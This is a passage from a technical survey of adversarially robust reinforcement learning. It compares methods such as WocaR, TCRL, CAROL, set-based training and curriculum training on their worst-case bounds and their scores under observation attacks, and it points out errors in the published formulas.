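Regret-based training had its clearest advantage in highway driving. In one test, an attacker intervened about six times per episode, at moments it judged critical. It changed RADIAL's action in 5 per cent of attempts and WocaR's in 12 per cent, but their scores fell from around 22 or more to 4.2 for RADIAL and 6.6 for WocaR. The regret-based agent, RAD-CHT, changed its action in 60 per cent of attempts and still scored 20.1, apparently because it drove in a way that made wrong actions less harmful.

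On Atari, RAD-PPO outscored WocaR in every test under attack, but the WocaR and RADIAL agents were built on DQN. Under the learned attacker, ordinary PPO scored 18,309 on RoadRunner, while ordinary DQN scored 1,193. RAD-DRN is the fairer comparison, and its results against WocaR are mixed. It did much worse than WocaR on Pong, where Belaire and colleagues say the sparse, similar rewards give it little to learn from. The learned attacker also moved the whole picture by several pixels, which is a different kind of change from the small shifts in brightness that WocaR trains against.

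The robot results depend heavily on who trained the agents. Belaire and colleagues' WocaR agent on HalfCheetah scored 3,993 without an attack and 3,530 under the MAD attack at a budget of 0.15, compared with 4,426 and 4,240 for RAD-PPO. Liang and colleagues had reported 6,032 and 5,850 for WocaR at the same budget. Belaire and colleagues did not use a learned attacker on the robots, so these tests give little evidence about the worst-case return.

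### Worst-case cost in constrained tasks: TCRL

In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, for instance for entering a hazardous area, and the expected total cost must stay below a limit. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, carry WocaR's operator over to this setting. The worst case is now the highest cost, so the minimum becomes a maximum:

$$(\mathcal T Q_c)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q_c(s',a')\Big].$$

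The maximum over a superset is never lower than the maximum over the original set, so a relaxation gives an upper bound on the worst-case cost. Safety requires an upper bound because if the bound is within the limit, the true cost is too. Xu and colleagues mistakenly call it a lower bound.

A more serious problem is that their printed training target takes the minimum over the possible-action set, when it should take the maximum. With no immediate cost, $\gamma=0.9$ and next-state costs of 1 and 0.5, the correct target is 0.9, but the printed one is 0.45. A critic trained on it would estimate costs as if the adversary always provoked the least costly action. Their contraction proof also uses a minimum, but it doesn't reveal the error because the operator is a contraction with either a minimum or a maximum. The code may use the maximum.

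TCRL is designed for attacks in which each perturbation builds on the previous one, such as a false position reading that drifts steadily. The possible-action set accounts for every perturbation in the usual box, so it also covers these attacks as long as they stay inside the box. TCRL adds two constraints that limit how strongly rewards at nearby steps correlate and how fast their distribution changes. These are meant to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

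In the tests, a simulated ball or car had to circle a hazard or run between two boundaries. The next table gives the average cost under two attackers for TCRL and for an agent trained against the second attacker.

| Attacker and agent | Ball-Circle | Ball-Run | Car-Circle | Car-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting attack, TCRL | 3.84 | 1.56 | 2.38 | 0.18 |
| Drifting attack, adversarial training | 25.32 | 29.32 | 2.80 | 0.36 |
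| Cost-maximising attack, TCRL | 15.56 | 6.62 | 7.58 | 0.72 |
| Cost-maximising attack, adversarial training | 8.58 | 4.58 | 2.74 | 0.44 |

The drifting attack is probably far from the strongest possible attack on TCRL, although Xu and colleagues call it the worst case. TCRL's costs were higher under the simpler cost-maximising attack in all four tasks, and adversarial training did better than TCRL under that attack. TCRL also earned more reward under the drifting attack than without any attack, even though the attack is supposed to reduce reward.

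Removing the cost critic raised the cost under the drifting attack from 3.84 to 17.54 on Ball-Circle and from 0.18 to 20.52 on Car-Run. The cost was zero in both tasks with the critic but without the two reward constraints, so most of the safety seems to come from the critic.

### Other successors

Several later methods use related operators. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) considers an adversary that alters the agent's action directly and proves that the corresponding operator is a contraction. Liang and colleagues note that this case needs no relaxation, because the set of actions the adversary can cause is known. Zhao and colleagues define a worst-case operator for their radio agent and give a similar convergence result for a fixed policy.

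*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (2026) concerns small drones that must keep their distance from one another when GPS signals are weak or falsified. It uses a linear approximation of the value function near the next state, so the minimum can be computed with a closed-form formula instead of a search. It bounds the approximation error by assuming that the gradient of the value function changes slowly.

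*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* notes that WocaR-RL had not been shown to work for continuous actions with algorithms that reuse old experience. Its own method, VALT, softens the minimum. The adversary chooses a probability distribution $\nu$ over permitted observations and pays a penalty for departing from a fixed distribution $p$, such as uniform noise. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the value is

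$$V(s)=\min_\nu\Big\{\mathbb E_{\hat s\sim\nu}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]+\alpha\,D_f(\nu\,\|\,p)\Big\},$$

where $D_f$ measures how far the two distributions differ. The adversary's value is the agent's value with the sign reversed, so the agent's critic can serve both and no separate attacker has to learn from play.

The penalty makes the softened value at least as high as the hard minimum, so it is not a lower bound on the worst case. Suppose the next state again has actions worth 1 and 0.5, and random noise leads the agent to take each half the time. Depending on $\alpha$, the softened value lies between 0.5, the worst case, and 0.75, the average under noise.

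## Bounding the return of a whole episode: CAROL

WocaR-RL trains an agent using a critic's estimate of its return under attack, and that estimate can be wrong. CAROL (certifiably robust reinforcement learning) instead calculates a lower bound on the return by simulation. It learns a model of the environment, then runs the policy and the model together on sets of states large enough to contain every state an adversary could cause. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, describe it as the first method to guarantee robustness over an episode when states and actions are continuous. Methods that check one decision at a time can't do this because, as *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out, they don't account for long-horizon effects.

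### The worst-case rollout

The simulation starts from a single known state and a total reward of zero. At each step, it does the following:

1. Widen the box of possible true states by $\varepsilon$ in every coordinate. The result contains every observation the adversary could report.
2. Use a relaxation to bound the policy's actions over that wider box.
3. Pass the original box of true states and the box of actions through the model, which is also a neural network. This gives a box of next states and an interval of rewards.
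4. Widen both by $\varepsilon_E$, the measured error of the model.
5. Add the reward interval to the running total.

After $T$ steps, the lower end of the total is a lower bound on the reward from that starting state. The third step uses the box of true states because the adversary changes only what the agent sees. The general technique is called abstract interpretation and comes from program verification. IBP is its simplest form for neural networks.

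CAROL allows randomness in the policy and the environment only as added noise whose spread doesn't depend on the state. For each of $N$ starting states, the procedure draws this noise at random and finds the worst case for that draw. It then averages the results. This in effect lets the adversary know all future noise in advance, which can make the bound too low but never too high.

The certificate is the sequence of boxes. To check it, a verifier only has to confirm that each box contains everything the policy and the model can produce from the previous box.

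Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a two-step problem. The state is one number, which starts at 1. The next state is $s'=s+a+e$, where $e$ is random noise, and the reward is $s+a$. The policy's action is the observed state, $a=\hat s$, and the adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The table leaves out the noise, which has mean 0.

| | No attack | All attacks up to 0.5 |
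|---|---|---|
| First observation and action | 1 | [0.5, 1.5] |
| First reward | 2 | [1.5, 2.5] |
| Second true state | 2 | [1.5, 2.5] |
| Second observation and action | 2 | [1, 3] |
| Second reward | 4 | [2.5, 5.5] |
| Total | 6 | [4, 8] |

The agent earns 6 without an attack and at least 4 under any attack. This bound is exact, because an adversary who lowers both observations by 0.5 reduces the total to 4. Using intervals doesn't loosen the bound in this problem because every quantity rises with the observations, so one attack can push all of them to their lowest values together.

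### Why the boxes grow over a long horizon

Changing one sign makes the same calculation useless, as a second example, not from Yang and colleagues' paper, shows. Suppose the next state is $s'=s-a$, without noise, and the policy $a=\hat s$ and the budget of 0.5 stay the same. The agent is now trying to bring the state to zero. If the adversary adds an error $\delta$ to the observation, the next state is $s-(s+\delta)=-\delta$. After the first step, the true state therefore stays within 0.5 of zero, however long the episode lasts.

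Interval arithmetic does not account for the cancellation. If the box of true states has half-width $w$, the box of actions has half-width $w+0.5$. Subtracting one interval from another adds their half-widths, so the next box has half-width $2w+0.5$.

| Steps | True half-width | Interval half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 511.5 |
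| 20 | 0.5 | 524,287.5 |

Suppose the agent's penalty at each step is the distance of the new state from zero. Over ten steps, the worst attack causes a total penalty of 5, but the interval bound only guarantees that the total is at most 1,018.

The intervals have the same widths in Yang and colleagues' example, where the sign is positive, and they are correct there because the policy amplifies every error. Interval arithmetic gives the same widths whether a controller corrects its errors or doubles them. This is the independence problem that made the IBP bounds on a single network too wide, but here the excess width compounds with every step.

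CROWN can avoid part of this growth if it bounds the policy and the model as one combined network, because the two occurrences of $s$ then cancel. If it instead computes a box of actions first and passes that box to the model, it loses the link between state and action, as IBP does. The published algorithm lists bounding the policy and bounding the model as separate steps. Yang and colleagues use IBP for training and CROWN for the final evaluation.

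### The loss and the Lagrange multiplier

CAROL builds on model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which alternates between improving its model on real experience and training the policy on experience simulated with that model. CAROL adds a robustness loss, the nominal return in the model minus the lower bound on the return under attack:

$$L_{\text{sym}}=R^{o}-R_{\min}.$$

Training should improve the ordinary policy loss $L_{\text{normal}}$ while keeping $L_{\text{sym}}$ below a chosen threshold $\Delta$. To enforce the threshold, CAROL uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight that changes during training:

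$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ L_{\text{normal}}+\lambda\,(L_{\text{sym}}-\Delta),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha'(L_{\text{sym}}-\Delta)\big).$$

Here $\alpha'$ is a step size. With a threshold of 1, a robustness loss of 3 and a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.2. The weight keeps rising while the loss is above the threshold and falls once the loss is below it, which shifts the emphasis of training back to reward. SA-PPO and RADIAL instead use fixed weights that the developer has to choose.

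The threshold limits how much return the agent can lose but does not set a minimum return. A low robustness loss, like low regret, does not imply a high return, so only the ordinary loss trains the agent to play well.

Yang and colleagues trained with one-step rollouts in all their experiments, so $L_{\text{sym}}$ is the reward an adversary could take away immediately by changing the current action. Like the regret approximation of Belaire and colleagues, it misses any damage that appears only later. CAROL calculates a multi-step bound only when evaluating an agent. Yang and colleagues do not explain why they trained with one-step rollouts. Longer rollouts would take more computation, and the growing boxes would probably make the bounds too loose to guide training.

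The paper also states a theorem that training converges to a policy that is robust and passes the final check. The proof is that the algorithm follows a standard method for constrained optimisation, but that method can fail to converge for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The training constraint also covers one step, so meeting it does not imply a good bound over ten steps.

### What the theorem guarantees

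The bound from the rollout holds for the learned model. To transfer it to the real environment, Yang and colleagues assume that in any state and for any action, the model's prediction is within $\varepsilon_E$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta_E$. Let $\hat R^{\#}$ be the average lower bound over $N$ rollouts. Their Theorem 1 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the worst-case return $R$ satisfies

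$$R\ \ge\ \hat R^{\#}-\frac{1}{\sqrt\delta}\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}[R^{\#}]}{N}}-\big(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\big)\,C.$$

The middle term accounts for the chance that the sampled starting states and noise are unrepresentative. The experiments used 25 starting states, so at 95 per cent confidence ($\delta=0.05$) the term is $4.47/5=0.89$ standard deviations of the bound across rollouts.

The last term covers rollouts in which the model's error exceeds $\varepsilon_E$. The experiments used $\delta_E=0.1$, so the chance that this happens at least once in 10 steps can be as high as $1-0.9^{10}=0.65$. This upper limit rises to 0.88 for 20 steps and is practically 1 for a full episode of 1,000 steps.

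The size of $C$ therefore decides whether the guarantee has any content. The appendix gives a formula for it, which can be written as

$$C=L_r(1+L_\pi)\,d_E\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac{1-q^{\,i-1}}{1-q},\qquad q=L_E L_\pi.$$

The Lipschitz constants $L_r$, $L_\pi$ and $L_E$ are the largest factors by which the reward function, the policy and the model can magnify a difference in their inputs. $d_E$ is the largest error the model makes on any input. If $q=0.5$, errors shrink over time and the sum is 16 for 10 steps. If $q=2$, the sum is 1,013 for 10 steps and over a million for 20.

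For example, if $L_r=L_\pi=1$, $L_E=2$ and $d_E=0.1$, then $C$ is about 203 for 10 steps, and the theorem subtracts 65 per cent of it, or 132. CAROL's agent on the HalfCheetah robot earns about 58 in 10 steps on average, so a correction of this size would leave no useful guarantee.

Yang and colleagues report none of these constants, and their plots show $\hat R^{\#}$ divided by the horizon, before either subtraction, so the bars are not the lower bounds that the theorem guarantees. Reducing $\delta_E$ from 0.1 to 0.001 would shrink the last term, since its factor for 10 steps would fall from 0.65 to 0.01. But $\varepsilon_E$ would then have to cover 99.9 per cent of the model's errors instead of 90 per cent, which would widen every box in the rollout.

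The formula for $C$ also seems to give too small a value. The next state depends on the current state both directly and through the action, but $q$ includes only the path through the action. If a policy ignores its observations, $L_\pi=0$ and so $q=0$, which implies that an error in one step has no effect on the next. But in an environment such as $s'=s+a$, the error carries over in full. To cover both paths, $q$ may have to be as large as $L_E(1+L_\pi)$. In the illustration, this raises $q$ from 2 to 4 and the sum for 10 steps from 1,013 to 116,505.

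A version of the theorem for discrete actions in deterministic environments has a different fault. As printed, it subtracts $T(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$, where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. The resulting bound can never exceed $T\,r_{\min}$, the least any policy can earn. The proof multiplies the subtracted amount by $1-(1-\delta_E)^T$, a factor the theorem should probably include.

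The assumption about the model is hard to satisfy in practice. Yang and colleagues measured $\varepsilon_E$ on a held-out fifth of the recorded data, but the theorem requires the same accuracy in every state, including states the agent reaches only under attack, which the data may not contain. The published rollout also has no rule for ending an episode early. Hopper, Walker2d and Ant normally stop when the robot falls, so unless the code handles this, the total may include rewards from steps after a fall.

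### Certified bounds on simulated robots

Yang and colleagues trained CAROL with a perturbation budget of 0.075 on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.05 on Walker2d and Ant. For the certified bounds, they cut the budget to 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. They explain that tight certification over many steps is difficult because approximation error accumulates. They plot the bounds at the full training budgets in an appendix but do not discuss them.

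At 1/255, CAROL's agents had better bounds than MBPO's when each method used the model it had learned in training. The bounds weakened as the horizon grew. On Ant, whose observations have the most coordinates, CAROL no longer gave a good bound at 10 steps, and on HalfCheetah it failed at 20. An episode on these robots lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the HalfCheetah certificates failed within the first 2 per cent of a full-length episode. In some cases CROWN could not produce a number, and the plots show these as minus infinity.

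Setting the model's error to zero raised the bounds and made Walker2d's reasonable over longer horizons, but the general trend hardly changed. A better model alone would not solve the problem. Most of the loss seems to come from the relaxation, the adversary's accumulated influence, or both.

SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO learn no model, so to compare them with CAROL, Yang and colleagues trained five further models on data from random policies and evaluated every agent with them. CAROL's bounds were slightly worse with these models than with its own, but consistently better than the bounds for SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO. Random policies rarely make a robot run, so these models may be inaccurate in the states that matter most for a trained agent.

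A low bound also doesn't show that an agent is fragile, because the agent may just be hard to verify. CAROL trains its policy to keep the model's predicted reward within narrow interval limits, so its boxes should stay small in this kind of test. The comparison supports the claim that CAROL's agents are easier to certify, but it is weaker evidence that they earn more reward under the worst attack.

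In sample rollouts, the certified value was always below the return under the MAD attack, which searches for the largest change in the agent's action. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the bound is sound. But the worst-case return is also below the return under MAD, so a bound could be slightly too high and still be below the return under MAD. The gap between the certified value and the return under MAD grew with the horizon, either because MAD was too weak or because the errors in the bound added up.

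### Returns under attack

The next table gives average returns over 100 episodes, with standard deviations, first without an attack and then under MAD at the full training budget.

| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | 3,246 ± 76 / 2,874 ± 203 | 3,816 ± 212 / 3,617 ± 228 | 7,706 ± 710 / 2,315 ± 567 | 4,052 ± 526 / 406 ± 84 |
| SA-PPO | 3,424 ± 164 / 3,214 ± 285 | 4,272 ± 222 / 4,444 ± 286 | 3,194 ± 651 / 3,232 ± 660 | 5,369 ± 96 / 5,327 ± 113 |
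| RADIAL-PPO | 3,547 ± 167 / 3,100 ± 368 | 2,935 ± 272 / 3,023 ± 382 | 3,687 ± 439 / 3,410 ± 684 | 4,694 ± 220 / 4,479 ± 233 |
| CAROL | 3,290 ± 105 / 3,201 ± 101 | 3,784 ± 329 / 3,774 ± 260 | 5,822 ± 2,402 / 3,962 ± 900 | 5,697 ± 278 / 5,362 ± 243 |

The comparison with MBPO is the most informative, because CAROL differs from it only in the robustness loss. On Ant, that loss raised the return under attack from 406 to 5,362, and the nominal return rose too. On HalfCheetah, it raised the return under attack by 71 per cent and lowered the nominal return by 24 per cent. On Hopper and Walker2d, MAD had little effect on MBPO to begin with, so the robustness loss had little room to help.

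CAROL's results against the other robust methods were mixed. It led SA-PPO by 35 points on Ant, far less than the spread between episodes. The two were level on Hopper, and SA-PPO scored 18 per cent higher on Walker2d.

HalfCheetah is the only robot on which CAROL has a sizeable lead, and its nominal returns there varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2,402. The attack also reduced its return by almost a third. The RADIAL agent in this comparison was weaker than the original. Oikarinen and colleagues reported 4,480 for RADIAL-PPO on HalfCheetah under MAD at the same budget, which is more than CAROL's 3,962.

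MAD is a weak test of the worst case, as the experiments with the RS attack and with learned attackers showed. Yang and colleagues used neither, so it is unknown how CAROL would do against an attacker that plans ahead. This gap matters more for CAROL than for most methods because CAROL trains with a one-step loss.

CAROL needed less experience than the PPO-based methods, training for 500,000 to 900,000 steps compared with their 2 million or more, although each step took about twice as long as in MBPO. A variant that computed the ordinary policy loss from real instead of simulated experience needed 5 million steps to train on Ant. Yang and colleagues attribute the variation between training runs to their use of a single model, whereas other model-based methods often average over several.

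### Richer sets: set-based reinforcement learning

The growth of the boxes in the example $s'=s-a$ comes from the shape of the sets, and a richer shape prevents it. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use zonotopes, which have the form

$$\mathcal Z=\{c+G\beta:\ \beta_j\in[-1,1]\ \text{for every } j\}.$$

The vector $c$ is the centre of the set. Each column of the matrix $G$, called a generator, is a direction in which the set extends, and the coefficient $\beta_j$ gives the position along the $j$-th generator. Several coordinates can depend on the same coefficient, so the set can represent coordinates that vary together.

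In the example, the state after the first step is $-0.5\beta_1$, where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the adversary's first and second choices. The next observation and action are both $-0.5\beta_1+0.5\beta_2$. Subtracting the action from the state cancels $\beta_1$ and leaves $-0.5\beta_2$, so the half-width stays at 0.5 at every later step.

Zonotopes pass through linear layers without losing precision. For a hidden unit whose input may be positive or negative, the method replaces the ReLU with a straight line and adds a new generator to cover the error. The number of generators therefore grows with every layer, which increases memory use and computation.

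The training algorithm builds on DDPG. Its simpler version, SA-PC, carries a zonotope of observations through the policy network and, in effect, maximises

$$Q(s,c_{\mathcal A})-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\sum_j\ln(\text{width of the action set in coordinate } j),$$

where $c_{\mathcal A}$ is the centre of the set of actions and $\eta$ is a weight. In the experiments $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.1, so halving the width of one coordinate was worth as much as an increase of 0.69 in the estimated return. The logarithm makes this gain the same whether the width is large or tiny. Unlike SA-DQN's hinge, the penalty never stops, and in principle it favours a policy that ignores its observations altogether. The other version, SA-SC, also carries the set through the critic and penalises the spread of its values.

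During training, SA-PC thus bounds only the network's output in a single state, as SA-PPO does. After training, a tool called CORA propagates the sets through the known equations of motion to enclose every state the system can reach, in continuous time. For tasks whose cost is a weighted distance from a goal, these reachable sets give a lower bound on the return. The bound uses no learned model, so it has no model error as long as the equations describe the real system.

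The formula that Wendl and colleagues print for this bound can fail because it takes the width of the weighted sum of the coordinates, in which errors with opposite signs cancel. If a vehicle's position could be off by $\beta$ in one direction and $-\beta$ in the other, with equal weights and the goal at the centre, the cost could be as high as 2, but the formula gives 0. The navigation task uses equal weights. The code may add the widths separately, which would be correct.

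They tested the method on a pendulum, two drone models and a navigation task. These had two to six state variables, and the networks had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Their agents could be verified for perturbations up to nine times larger than agents trained with the other methods. Verification was also faster. CORA took 2 seconds to verify the set-trained navigation agent and 423 seconds to verify the ordinary one, and two other tools could verify only the set-trained agent.

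Agents trained on attacks did better against those attacks, but their verified return was no better than ordinary agents'. Wendl and colleagues conclude that adversarial training only improves robustness to the attack it uses. But a verified return is a lower bound and may be low because the sets are loose, so the result doesn't establish this. It does show that adversarial training alone will not give an agent a certificate.

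The SA-PC drone was the most robust but also more cautious, climbing more slowly and reaching its goal later. Training took less than twice as long as ordinary DDPG on the small tasks, but almost eight times as long on Hopper. No available tool could verify the Hopper agent, so its robustness was again tested only with random noise and MAD attacks. CAROL gets around this obstacle by replacing the simulator with a learned model, a network that a relaxation can bound. Wendl and colleagues did not include CAROL in their comparison.

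### Later work

Later methods also train with sets, but most of them certify single decisions. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), co-written by two of CAROL's three inventors, trains a congestion controller, a program that decides how much data a computer may have in transit on a network. The developer specifies a rule, for example that the controller must not send more when delays are long. Interval bounds give the range of decisions the controller could make in all such situations, and the distance between this range and the permitted one is included in the reward. Compared with the same controller without certificates, the 95th percentile of delay fell by up to 78 per cent, while bandwidth use stayed about the same. The method needs no model of the network, but a certificate for one decision does not bound the return.

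*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies zonotopes to robot arms that act on camera images. The perturbation is a small shift of the camera. Sets become far too loose as they pass through a large image network, so the method leaves that network unchanged and starts from a zonotope of its outputs, sized from measured camera shifts. A multiplier like CAROL's keeps the set of actions below a target width. The policy refines its action in several small steps of the form $x+v(x)\,\mathrm dt$, and the method keeps the same coefficients for both occurrences of $x$, which avoids the error in the example $s'=s-a$. The agents learn by imitation, without rewards. The guarantee limits how far the action moves, and it holds with high probability for random camera shifts rather than for the worst one.

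*BernBRS* (2026) also trains an agent on HalfCheetah, using PPO with a penalty on the IBP width of the mean action, much like the relaxation version of SA-PPO. The penalty is meant to make the controller easier to analyse with backward reachability, which computes the states from which a system can reach a given set. The agent, from a single training run, earned an ordinary, uncertified return of 4,339 on average over 10 episodes.

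Work on certifying the return has mostly moved to policies with added noise. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* adjusts how strongly an agent avoids risk during training to raise its certified bound. It presents this as the first attempt to improve such certificates rather than only compute them, although CAROL had pursued the same aim three years earlier.

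## Combining attacks with bounds: curriculum training and mixed losses

CAROL trains on bounds and ATLA trains on attacks, but the two methods differ in so many other ways that it is hard to tell from their scores whether bounds or attacks are the better source of worst cases. Methods that can use both allow a more direct comparison. In reinforcement learning, the main example raises the perturbation budget in stages and can train each stage with bounds or with attacks. In image classification, several leading methods combine both in a single loss.

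### Raising the budget in stages

RADIAL's budget grows to 1/255 within a single training run. Junlin Wu and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, aim for budgets of up to 25/255. Their method, bootstrapped opportunistic curriculum learning (BCL), approaches the target in stages 1/255 apart. In its attack-based form, a stage runs as follows:

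1. Take the best network so far and train it for 4.5 million frames, while the budget rises from the previous stage's level to the new one.
2. Score the result by its nominal return plus the average of its returns under attack at the old and new budgets.
3. Repeat the training from the same starting network, up to $K$ times, and keep the best result. The stage can end early if a run reaches a set threshold.
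4. Test that network at larger budgets, and continue with the first one it cannot yet withstand.

The score includes the nominal return because networks that play well without an attack were more stable in later stages. In Pong, the threshold for ending a stage or skipping a budget is 20 points out of 21, both with and without an attack.

Wu and Vorobeychik test two versions. The conservative one always completes all $K$ runs (five in BankHeist, three in the other games) and never skips a budget. The opportunistic one can move on after a single run and skips as far as the thresholds allow, usually one or two stages at a time.

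### Bounds or attacks within a stage

A stage can use RADIAL's overlap penalty, computed from IBP bounds. The alternative takes RADIAL's other design, the strict bound on the DQN loss, and replaces the bounds with the network's actual outputs at an attacked observation $\hat s$:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(B-Q(\hat s,a)\big)^2+\sum_{y\ne a}\big(Q(s,y)-Q(\hat s,y)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $B$ is DQN's regression target. The attack looks for the observation that makes the agent choose actions with low value in the true state. It takes one gradient step from a random starting point, and the algorithm stores the perturbation with the experience so that later updates can reuse it. A stored perturbation becomes outdated as the network changes, so Wu and Vorobeychik keep only the latest 50,000 steps of experience, a quarter of what RADIAL keeps.

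The two kinds of training follow slightly different schedules. The RADIAL stages start at 1/255, never skip, and repeat a run only if the nominal score is too low. They end when that score stays too low for two stages in a row, and the reported agent is the best one from these stages. The attack stages start at 3/255 with a network already trained with RADIAL, so even the "attack-based" agents have had some training on bounds.

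### Scores on four Atari games

Wu and Vorobeychik ran the whole procedure three times per game and tested each agent over 20 episodes with four attacks. One attack is PGD with 30 steps. The other three take a single gradient step from a random start, and two of them try 1,000 starts per frame. For each repetition, the table lists the lowest average score under any of the four attacks at the middle budget tested.

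| Training | Pong, 20/255 | Freeway, 15/255 | BankHeist, 10/255 | RoadRunner, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RADIAL agent | −21 | 13.4 | 0 | 495 |
| Attacks, one run per stage | −21 / −21 / −21 | 9.6 / 17.9 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1,100 / 15 / 10 |
| Attacks, conservative BCL | 21 / 21 / 20.5 | 25.9 / 21.6 / 22.6 | 693 / 956 / 989 | 13,205 / 11,405 / 19,110 |
| Attacks, opportunistic BCL | 20.7 / 21 / 20.9 | 26.6 / 25.9 / 23.7 | 664 / 923 / 1,004 | 15,670 / 15,785 / 18,735 |
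| RADIAL loss, one run per stage | −21 / −21 / −21 | 0.2 / 22.5 / 11.6 | 1,243 / 60 / 199 | 37,865 / 45,320 / 17,050 |
| RADIAL loss, BCL | −21 / −20.9 / 21 | 21.2 / 25.9 / 29.8 | 1,224 / 1,201 / 1,161 | 37,865 / 45,320 / 37,995 |

Training on attacks clearly works better in Pong, where all six BCL agents trained that way won nearly every point even at 25/255. Training with bounds works better in BankHeist and, by a wide margin, in RoadRunner. The two approaches are about even in Freeway at this budget, though the RADIAL agents scored higher there at 10/255, with 32.2 to 33.4 points against 26.7 to 31.2.

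At a perturbation size of 15/255, the advantage of bounds disappears. In BankHeist, the RADIAL agents' scores fell to between 9 and 229, while five of the six attack-trained agents still scored above 240. In RoadRunner, no agent with only one kind of BCL training scored above 6,500. Nominal scores stayed close to those of ordinary DQN throughout, and the largest loss was about 11 per cent.

Wu and Vorobeychik also continued training one RADIAL agent in BankHeist and one in RoadRunner with attack stages. They could not do the same in Pong and Freeway. In BankHeist, six more runs raised the score at 15/255 from 229 to 962. In RoadRunner, three more runs raised it from 6,350 to 25,325, four times the best score from either kind of training alone. These are the largest gains from combining the two, but each comes from a single agent. The RoadRunner agent also needed a learning rate a thousand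 times smaller than usual, because its nominal score otherwise collapsed.

### How much comes from the schedule

The RADIAL rows are the cleaner comparison, because all three start from the same loss and differ mainly in how they use it. In RoadRunner, raising the budget in stages was enough for two of the three agents, which never needed a repeated run. In BankHeist, staging alone succeeded once in three attempts, and repeating runs made it succeed every time. The schedule therefore explains most of the improvement over the original RADIAL agent in these two games. The results also show that IBP bounds can remain useful at ten times RADIAL's original budget if the network adapts to them gradually.

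For attacks, the evidence is less clear. The agents with one run per stage began from ordinary DQN, while the BCL agents began from RADIAL, so the difference between them reflects both repeated runs and a better starting point. Extra training time alone probably doesn't explain it, since the single-run Pong agents went through 25 stages and still lost every point. Training nine agents per game at a fixed budget and picking the best was not enough either. The best agents scored −0.8 in Pong, 0 in Freeway, 15 in BankHeist and 4,690 in RoadRunner at the budgets in the table.

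Even with the schedule, whether the loss uses bounds or attacks still determines the outcome in Pong and RoadRunner. But the attack-based loss has the same form as the strict bound, which Oikarinen and colleagues had found inferior to the overlap penalty, so the comparison changes both the form of the loss and the source of the worst case. Computing the overlap penalty from attacked outputs would separate the two effects.

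One training run takes about 12 hours on a graphics card, and a conservative attack-trained agent needs between 36 and 66 runs, or up to 33 days on one card. The opportunistic version needs between 18 and 44 runs, and the RADIAL version between 8 and 29. Wu and Vorobeychik write that skipping cuts training time by more than half in every game. Their run counts show a cut that large in Pong and Freeway, but only 44 per cent in RoadRunner and 31 per cent in BankHeist.

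### Each kind of training has its own blind spot

Agents that were robust to one of the four attacks were not always robust to the others. One RADIAL-trained Pong agent won every point under PGD at 25/255 and lost every point when the attacker tried many random starts. Wu and Vorobeychik found that this network's gradients were almost zero nearly everywhere, so PGD had no direction to follow. In RoadRunner at 15/255, another RADIAL agent scored 41,045 under PGD and 6,350 under a random-start attack.

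Agents trained on attacks tended to have the opposite weakness. One BankHeist agent scored at least 1,147 points at 15/255 under the random-start attacks, which resemble those it had trained on, but only 251 under PGD. The BankHeist agent that trained on bounds first and then on attacks was less prone to either weakness, scoring 962 under PGD and at least 1,166 under the other attacks.

The original RADIAL agent also proved less robust at 5/255 in these tests than in those of Oikarinen and colleagues, who had used PGD with 10 steps. In Pong, its score fell from 21 to −17.7 when PGD took 30 steps. In BankHeist, its score fell from 1,182.5 to 581.5 under the strongest of the four attacks, while SA-DQN's hardly changed, at 1,126, so RADIAL went from slightly ahead of SA-DQN to far behind it. None of the four attacks plans ahead as PA-AD does, so all these scores may still be well above the worst-case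 return.

### The same schedule with PPO

Wu and Vorobeychik also trained PPO agents on two ProcGen games, FruitBot and Jumper, using only attacks in the new stages. RADIAL stages did not work in Jumper. One run per stage was enough for PPO, so these experiments test the staged budget without repeated runs.

In FruitBot, the schedule made little difference. On unseen levels at 20/255, agents trained on attacks of that size in a single stage scored between 20.4 and 23.6. Agents trained with the opportunistic schedule scored between 21.6 and 23.6 if they started from ordinary PPO, and between 17.9 and 21.1 if they started from RADIAL-PPO, so prior training on bounds doesn't always help. The schedule helped more in Jumper. On unseen levels at 40/255, agents trained at that budget in a single stage scored between 2.5 and 3.4, while those trained with the schedule scored between 4.1 and 4.4 from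 ordinary PPO and between 3.9 and 4.2 from RADIAL-PPO.

They left out Coinrun because they could match RADIAL-PPO's score at any perturbation budget by always taking the same action. This weakens RADIAL-PPO's Coinrun results, since an agent that ignores its observations is robust to every perturbation of them.

### Mixed losses in image classification

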